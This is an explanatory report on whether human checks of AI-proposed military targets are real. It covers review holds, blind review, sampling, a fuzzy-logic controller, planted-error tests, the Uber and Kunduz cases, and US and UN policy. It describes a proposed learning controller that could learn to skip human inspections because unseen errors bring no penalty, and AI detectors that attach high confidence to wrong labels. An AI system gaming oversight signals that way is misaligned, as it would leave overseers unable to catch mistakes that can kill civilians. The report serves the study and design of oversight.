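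Holds are best for serious and fairly rare problems, such as a possible school or a building nobody has looked at for years. Minor doubts can stay as warnings that staff can dismiss. A launcher about to fire may justify an emergency override, with a record of which officer used it and why. The arrangement has stopped working if staff clear holds in a few seconds, give the same reason every time, or are allowed to release a whole list at once.

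### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who has already seen the label "launcher" may look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is for operators to record their own answer before they see the label. The anchoring effect makes it plausible that this helps, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice and still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. The experiment cannot show how much answering first helped, because nobody in it saw the advice first.

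The time a check takes depends on how much the analyst has to do without the software's help. If the analyst must search an entire region before seeing the detector's results, the detector saves no time. Showing the analyst each suspected object with the detector's box and label removed is much faster. But an analyst who knows that the detector selected every picture also knows that it found something suspicious in each one.

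Mixing in pictures that the detector did not flag keeps analysts from knowing the software's answer. For the detector with 590 flags, adding an equal number of unflagged pictures would double the review from 29.5 to 59 hours. Taking only one flag in ten and mixing those with an equal number of unflagged pictures would add about three hours, and it would show whether analysts judge differently when they don't know the software's answer.

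This precaution fails if analysts learn to enter "unsure" and wait for the software. It also fails if they nearly always change their answer when the software disagrees, including in test cases where the software is wrong.

### Who makes the independent check

A second reviewer adds little by looking at the same image for 7.2 minutes. The two would do better to divide the evidence, with one examining the imagery and the other looking up who uses the building.

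In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law. It would exempt missile defence, where there may be only seconds to act.

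Requiring a non-AI source is a good start, but that source can contain the same mistake as the AI's output. The database behind the Minab strike was updated by hand and was out of date. If software had read that database and proposed the school as a target, a commander could have opened the same entry, called it a non-AI source and approved the strike. A better rule would require evidence that the AI had not used and that was recent enough for the kind of target. This would take longer, and for some targets no such evidence would exist.

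A large staff may also catch errors by accident, because someone in the room happens to know the place. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning groups have built-in checks and balances because their members have many kinds of expertise. Cutting a staff from 2,000 people to 20 saves a lot of labour, but it could remove many of these informal checks, and nobody has measured how many errors they caught.

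The United States had also employed people specifically to look for civilians. Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties in a 2019 law, and the Biden administration set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. NPR describes teams that helped commanders make sure targets were military and compile no-strike lists. The teams also pointed out where many civilians lived and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

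Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled this work back soon after taking office in 2025. An unnamed US official told NPR that the cuts left Central Command, which would later fight the war with Iran, with only one staff member assigned to preventing civilian casualties. One person checking 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each. But the official also said that commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do work the Pentagon had once planned centrally, so that person was probably not the only one doing it.

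The Minab attack also hit a public health clinic on the naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the clinic from the base by around 2024, and local media reported its opening in 2025. Someone whose job was to search for schools and clinics might well have found those reports. It is unknown whether a full team would have examined this target or persuaded commanders to remove it.

An independent check is weak if the second reviewer cites the same record as the first, or works for an officer whose success depends on the number of targets approved. Civilian-protection staff need the authority to block a target's approval, or at least to refer the target to someone senior who isn't responsible for the pace of strikes.

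### Sampling and slowing the flow

Sampling helps measure how well a process works. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, but there is about a one-in-eight chance that it will contain none. At half an hour per target, checking the sample would take 50 hours, compared with 500 for all the targets.

But finding two wrong targets does nothing about the other 18. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so a good result from a sample cannot replace checking the building a force is about to bomb. Israeli officers said their army used a sample in this way when it let them adopt Lavender's lists. A sample is better used to decide when a whole batch needs rechecking. It helps little if staff choose the sample themselves, or if they correct the errors they find and leave the rest of the batch alone.

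When there are too many targets to check, the simplest remedy is to send fewer each day. At half an hour per target, the staff in the invented example can check 480 a day. If 1,000 arrive every day, 520 will be waiting after the first day and 1,040 after the second. At the later pace of the Iran campaign, 300 to 500 a day, the same staff could almost keep up. The pressure was greatest on the first day, and commanders could have eased it by striking fewer targets at first.

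A decision on a fleeting target cannot wait in the same way, because delay might let a launcher fire on a town. The force may have to pull reviewers from planned strikes or pass the decision to a less busy headquarters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision when an autonomous weapon is about to use lethal force, with waivers and exclusions for defensive systems. Five seconds would prevent instant approval, but an officer who had not already studied the target could do little more in that time than read the label.

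A force needs to decide in advance what will make it slow down. For example, if the queue for review grows while the average time per check falls, reviewers are probably hurrying, and the force should stop adding planned targets until they catch up.

### Letting software decide how much to check

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* proposes automatically adjusting the checks for each target. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff wrote the paper, which West Point hosts, at the US Army War College in about 2022. They had in mind a war against a powerful army, with thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten American troops. If analysts must reinspect every detection, some targets may wait so long that they move or attack.

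The paper's controller takes two numbers from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence in the target and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high.

Nine rules cover the combinations of low, moderate and high. Low confidence and low tolerance call for maximum human involvement, while high confidence and high tolerance call for the minimum. In the example, four rules apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The controller then calculates:

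human involvement = sum of (weight of each rule × value of its outcome)

Minimum involvement counts as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. If one of the four rules calls for maximum involvement, two for moderate and one for minimum, the result is 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything in between means moderate.

At the maximum setting, a person verifies the AI's output at every stage. At the minimum setting, software finds the target, chooses the weapon and assesses the danger to civilians and friendly forces, and a person gives only the final validation and authorisation. The moderate setting works like the minimum, except that a person must inspect any output for which the AI's confidence or risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold.

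The proposal has a serious weakness when the AI gives a wrong identification a high confidence score. Suppose a detector was not trained on drainpipes and labels those in the workshop's yard as rocket tubes, with a score of 95. The commander, whose troops are under rocket fire, has set the dial to high. The controller then selects minimum involvement, so no image analyst looks at the pipes. The targeting officer receives a finished strike proposal with a high-confidence label, a suitable weapon and an estimate of low risk.

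Lowrance and colleagues recognise that detectors make mistakes on objects unlike their training images. But they treat the detector's score as a probability, even though it can be high for these objects. The detector also helps determine how much supervision it gets, so a single fault can cause both a wrong label and a missing check. They rely on the final human decision as a failsafe, but it will be a weak one if the officer sees only what the software has prepared.

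In the earlier search of 10,000 vehicles, the strict threshold produced 151 flags, of which 80 were launchers and 71 were other vehicles. If the force treated all 151 as high confidence and skipped the analyst's image check, it would save 7.6 hours. But it would also send all 71 harmless vehicles to the final officer, whereas about seven would remain if an analyst removed 90 per cent of the false flags.

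The same scheme looks much better where targets are common. If one vehicle in ten were a launcher, the strict threshold would flag about 800 launchers and 65 other vehicles, and skipping the check would save about 43 hours. The scheme therefore suits a tank battle in empty country better than a search for a few launchers among farm trucks.

A safer version would use error rates measured in similar terrain and weather, rather than the score alone. It would require a person to check the image wherever civilians might be present, whatever dial setting the commander chose. Analysts would also examine a random share of the targets in the minimum group. Lowrance and colleagues already recommend spot checks of sensor data without any cues from the AI, which can find targets the detector missed. They also say the likelihood of civilian harm could be added as an input to the controller.

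One of the paper's suggestions for later work could make matters worse. A program could learn how much human involvement to require, receiving a penalty whenever a person had to correct the result of an earlier choice. But people can't correct a target they never inspect, so unless a separate check found the mistake, the program would receive no penalty for skipping an inspection and would learn to skip more of them. The controller is still only a design, and the paper leaves experiments with it to future work.

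### Whether speed leaves room for judgement

Commanders who favour AI say it speeds up the work around a decision and leaves the decision to people. In a March 2026 statement reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He said AI can cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Joseph Votel, who led the same command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. Speed can also save a force's own troops when the enemy is looking for them.

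Software could give analysts more time to think about each target, even if the force handles many more targets. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts once spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis, which is less than two minutes of an hour spent on one target. If software cuts the time spent collecting information to three minutes and the force handles ten times as many targets, each target gets six minutes, three of them for analysis. But some of those three minutes must now go to checking what the software collected.

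Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was almost certainly the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The Commission lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but nobody speaking for the Pentagon.

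Critics outside the hearing have gone further, with more than 200 civil society groups and advocates calling in June for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains. The hearing's record includes a joint statement from that month. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports the groups' view that keeping a "human in the loop" risks "rubber-stamping" killings at much greater speed and scale. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

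Cooper and his critics could both be right, because they are making different claims. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds has made the final decision, as Cooper promised, but may have had no real chance to find a mistake. The commanders' argument depends on whether they use the time AI saves to check each target for longer, strike more targets or employ fewer people. The XVIII Airborne Corps's figure is an example of employing fewer people, and the first day in Iran of striking more targets. Central Command has published no comparable figure for time spent checking, so the claim that AI gave its officers more room for judgement in Iran remains unproven.

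A complete halt could do harm too, by removing tools that find civilians or identify old records. Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, using the same technology to improve it. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning needs legislative oversight "at a minimum". He also warned against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily, and expected the hard part to be loosening them in time as the software improves.

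The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports planning, develops targets or recommends weapons. Clark called this a "big change". The existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that sets no minimum time or number of sources or reviewers. Extending it to decision support would change little unless the new guidelines specified which checks people must make and when they must stop to make them.

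## Telling whether a human check was real

A policy that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" means little unless someone can tell afterwards whether the person who approved a target exercised any judgment, and a logged approval is not enough to show this.

### What a real check needs

For a check to be real, the operator needs relevant evidence, enough time to use it, the competence to understand it, and the power to refuse. An analyst who has a clear image of the drainpipes and enough time to study it still protects no one if the commander will bomb the workshop whatever the analyst finds.

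Devitt draws a similar list from philosophical work on moral responsibility. People are responsible for a decision only if they know the circumstances, can act on what they know, and are free to decide. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests for commanders and military lawyers. The operator must be able to explain why the software recommends a target, have time for a genuine legal assessment, and be able to dismiss the recommendation however high its confidence score.

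The explanation has to include the software's weak points, such as an inability to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Knowing them is useful but isn't evidence about a particular target, since an officer could describe the detector's faults perfectly without looking at the workshop's yard. An analyst with a reliable source inside the building could also verify the label "rocket workshop" without knowing how the software produced it.

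The power to refuse a target is the hardest condition to confirm from outside. A written rule may grant it, but officers who use it may still be penalized if their commander judges staff by the number of targets they produce. Investigators should therefore look at what happened after earlier refusals. The commander may have dropped the target, asked a more willing officer to approve it, or moved the officer who refused to another job.

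### What the records can show

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Whether there was time for a proper check | A screen left open over lunch looks like careful work |
| Sources opened | Whether the operator looked beyond the summary | People can open a document without reading or believing it |
| Rejection rate | How often the reviewer disagreed | It also depends on how many proposals were wrong |
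| Planted errors caught | Whether the reviewer notices known mistakes | The planted errors may be easier than real ones |

Investigators can learn more from very short approval times than from long ones. If a file holds five reports and the officer approves the target four seconds after opening it, the officer did not read the reports then, but may have studied the same site the day before. Averages can hide such approvals. An officer who approves 90 targets in ten seconds each and spends 28.5 minutes on each of another ten averages three minutes per target.

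A list of opened sources is better evidence, though the experiment with medical students showed that people can open the right entry and still follow a false alarm. The kind of source also matters. Devitt examined a 2023 promotional video in which Palantir advertised a secure digital record of what operators and AI do on its defence platform. The video and accompanying documents gave no clear guidance on how operators could verify the language model's output. A log might show that an officer asked the model ten questions about the workshop, but the answers would not be independent checks because they all came from the same model.

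Douer and Meyer measure the human's share of a decision by how uncertain the person's choice remains once the software's verdict is known. This measure does not work on a log that contains only targets the software proposed. The software's verdict is then always "target", so knowing it does not reduce uncertainty about the reviewer's choice. Any reviewer who rejects at least one proposal, even by accident, gets a share of 100 per cent. To use the measure, a force would also have to give reviewers objects that the software did not propose.

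### Two reviewers who reject 1 per cent

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 proposals and reject ten. One carefully checks the output of an excellent system, while the other barely looks at the output of a much worse system and rejects ten almost at random.

| | Excellent system, careful reviewer | Worse system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals among the 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
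| Proposals rejected | 10, of which 9 were wrong | 10, of which about 1 was wrong |
| Wrong proposals approved | 1 | About 99 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | About 45 | 0 or 1 |

Both reviewers reject 1 per cent of proposals, although one has let through about 99 times as many mistakes. To tell them apart, the force can mix in 50 proposals that it knows are wrong, such as a "rocket workshop" that staff have visited and found to be a plumber's yard. The careful reviewer, who catches nine mistakes in ten, should reject about 45 of these, while the inattentive one should reject one at most.

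Ten planted errors would usually be enough to separate these two, because someone who rejects 1 per cent at random would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time. Telling a good reviewer from a fairly good one takes many more, because a reviewer who catches 45 out of 50 could have a true catch rate from about 79 to 96 per cent.

The result also helps estimate how many real mistakes got through:

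estimated wrong proposals = real mistakes caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

If someone re-examines the careful reviewer's ten rejections and confirms that nine were correct, the estimated number of wrong proposals is 9 ÷ 0.9, or ten, so about one got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting a wrong map coordinate tests whether reviewers read the map, but not whether they would think of an innocent reason for a van driver's night visits.

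Planted errors can also make people look more alert than they normally are, because people search less thoroughly when what they are looking for is rare. In the careful reviewer's case, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 1 to almost 6 per cent. The force should spread the planted errors over weeks and not announce when they will appear. It should also include proposals it knows are right, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

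A false target must never reach a weapon, so these tests are safest on a copy of the system or on recorded missions. The sonar study by Smith and colleagues used inserted targets, which shows that such tests are practical with trained personnel. An exercise can also test whether a reviewer has the power to refuse. After the reviewer rejects a planted error, the organisers can see whether the commander accepts the rejection or presses for approval.

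### Asking the operators

Records can show what an operator did, but they are a poor guide to whether the operator felt able to do anything else. Devitt proposes asking, with new questions for the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which researchers study how someone made a decision. The questions cover three subjects:

- **Agency:** At which points did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and at which did you not?
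- **Capability:** When did you feel you had the skills and knowledge to decide, and when did you not?
- **Responsibility:** When did you feel responsible, precisely when did that feeling stop, and how did you work out which person or system was responsible?

For each, the interviewer also asks what in the process affected the feeling. An officer who approved the strike on the workshop might answer that they could question the weapon and the timing, but that the label "rocket workshop" was presented as settled fact. Investigators would then know to examine how the label reached the officer, which they might not think to do if they had only a list of clicks. Devitt would combine the interviews with existing tests of situational awareness, which measure whether people perceive what is happening, understand it and can anticipate what comes next.

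Feelings of responsibility are imperfect evidence. Devitt warns that people can feel too little responsibility, or so much that they suffer lasting psychological harm over events they did not control. After a bad strike, they may also choose their words with a court in mind, so they are likely to be more candid in routine interviews. Douer and Meyer's experiments are somewhat encouraging, because people's ratings of their own contribution correlated strongly with the share the model predicted, but the participants were students sorting rectangles and had no reason to protect themselves.

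Devitt's other tool is a scorecard for finding problems before a system enters service. The Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales published the original in 2021 for ordinary workplaces. Its researchers based it on a literature review and consultations with AI specialists, regulators and organisations that use AI. The original scorecard groups Australia's eight AI ethics principles under the human condition, worker safety and oversight, and users rate the risks from first idea to everyday use.

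Devitt adds military examples to some of the risks. An organisation may neglect its safeguards after six months without an incident. A tool designed to spot civilians near a target may end up helping to target everyone who moves there. The example most relevant to verification is a language model that turns incoming intelligence into recommended orders, when staff have no way to check their quality before sending them up the chain of command. If a force finds this problem using the scorecard, it can conclude that its check is not real without testing it with planted errors.

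Devitt does not report testing the new questions or the military scorecard with operators. The interview technique and the civilian scorecard are sensible starting points for the two proposals, but they do not show that either proposal would detect an empty check in targeting. A first trial could compare operators' answers with whether they caught planted errors.

### The Uber test car and the moral crumple zone

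The researcher M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having only partial control over the system. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Devitt applies the term to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018 after its software had repeatedly misclassified her.

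The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on her phone. But Uber had made her job harder in the year before the crash. In 2017 it removed the second person from each car, who had watched for hazards and written up problems. It had also turned down the car's safety settings because frequent alerts distracted the drivers. By then the cars rarely made mistakes, so drivers went hundreds of miles with almost nothing to do. Researchers have studied how attention fades in such work since the 1940s, when British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch.

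Devitt writes in the preprint of the chapter that a judge found the driver, Vasquez, solely liable and entirely blameworthy. Court reporting does not support this. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that prosecutors had originally charged her with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, and that the endangerment charge could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Devitt's source for the supposed ruling is an article from March 2019, more than four years before the plea. Her guilty plea did not establish that she alone was to blame.

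The case is still a fair example of a moral crumple zone, if the term does not imply innocence. Devitt accepts that Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Uber's managers also contributed by giving one person a task that people are known to do badly. A commander does something similar by cutting a targeting staff to a few people and then blaming the last one to click "approve".

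Devitt's military example is the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from removal from command to retraining. Devitt says that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack, although the 12 included a general.

### Why someone must still answer for the decision

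An officer who can shift blame to the software has less reason to check it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that a human must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. In August 2009, Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

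Accepting responsibility did not prevent the mistake, and Ramos does not claim that human judgement is reliable. He thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still argues that software can inform such a decision but cannot judge intent and context amid rubble, civilians and hidden fighters. This is a strong reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not show that someone given only ten seconds and a label would judge these things better than software.

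Commanders bear more responsibility than operators because they decide how many targets to process and how many people will check them. Devitt cites the legal scholar M. T. Miller, who argues that commanders must keep enough control over AI to prevent and suppress violations by their forces. In a 2013 case about soldiers' own safety, Britain's Supreme Court said it is easier to find a breach of duty in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than in decisions made in the field. If courts applied the same reasoning to civilian deaths, they would look more closely at whoever bought the software and set the staffing.

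In Devitt's account of blame, people who lack information are not to blame unless their own actions kept them from getting it. This suggests that an officer who could open the workshop's full file with one click, and had an hour to read it, must answer for not opening it. If the officer had no access to the file, or only 40 seconds to decide, most of the responsibility would belong to the people who arranged the work that way.

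Congress may write human responsibility into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a law would protect civilians better if it also required that the responsible person have the means to check. Otherwise it could just determine in advance who takes the blame.

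### What current policies require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires human judgement over the use of force, and commanders and operators must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). US Senator Gallego (2026) writes in a letter to Hegseth that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that such weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, let people stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

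These requirements do not generally extend to decision-support systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive defines weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says people still read the directive as covering the drone or munition but not the software that directs it. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even that definition would exclude a system like Maven when it only recommends a target and a person orders the strike, though the officer who gives the order must still obey the law of war.

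The directive may have changed since. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. Gallego had asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check whether a new version has replaced it.

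The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is broader. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context, and are less prone to automation bias. This wording covers decision support because it is not limited to weapons. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

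The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. Their provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This negotiating draft was about autonomous weapons, so it would not cover software that only advises a person. The draft calls for measures and the declaration calls for training, but neither specifies how a state should show that it has succeeded. A state could give its officers a one-hour lecture on automation bias and report compliance, but it would need something like a planted-error test to find out whether they now catch more mistakes.
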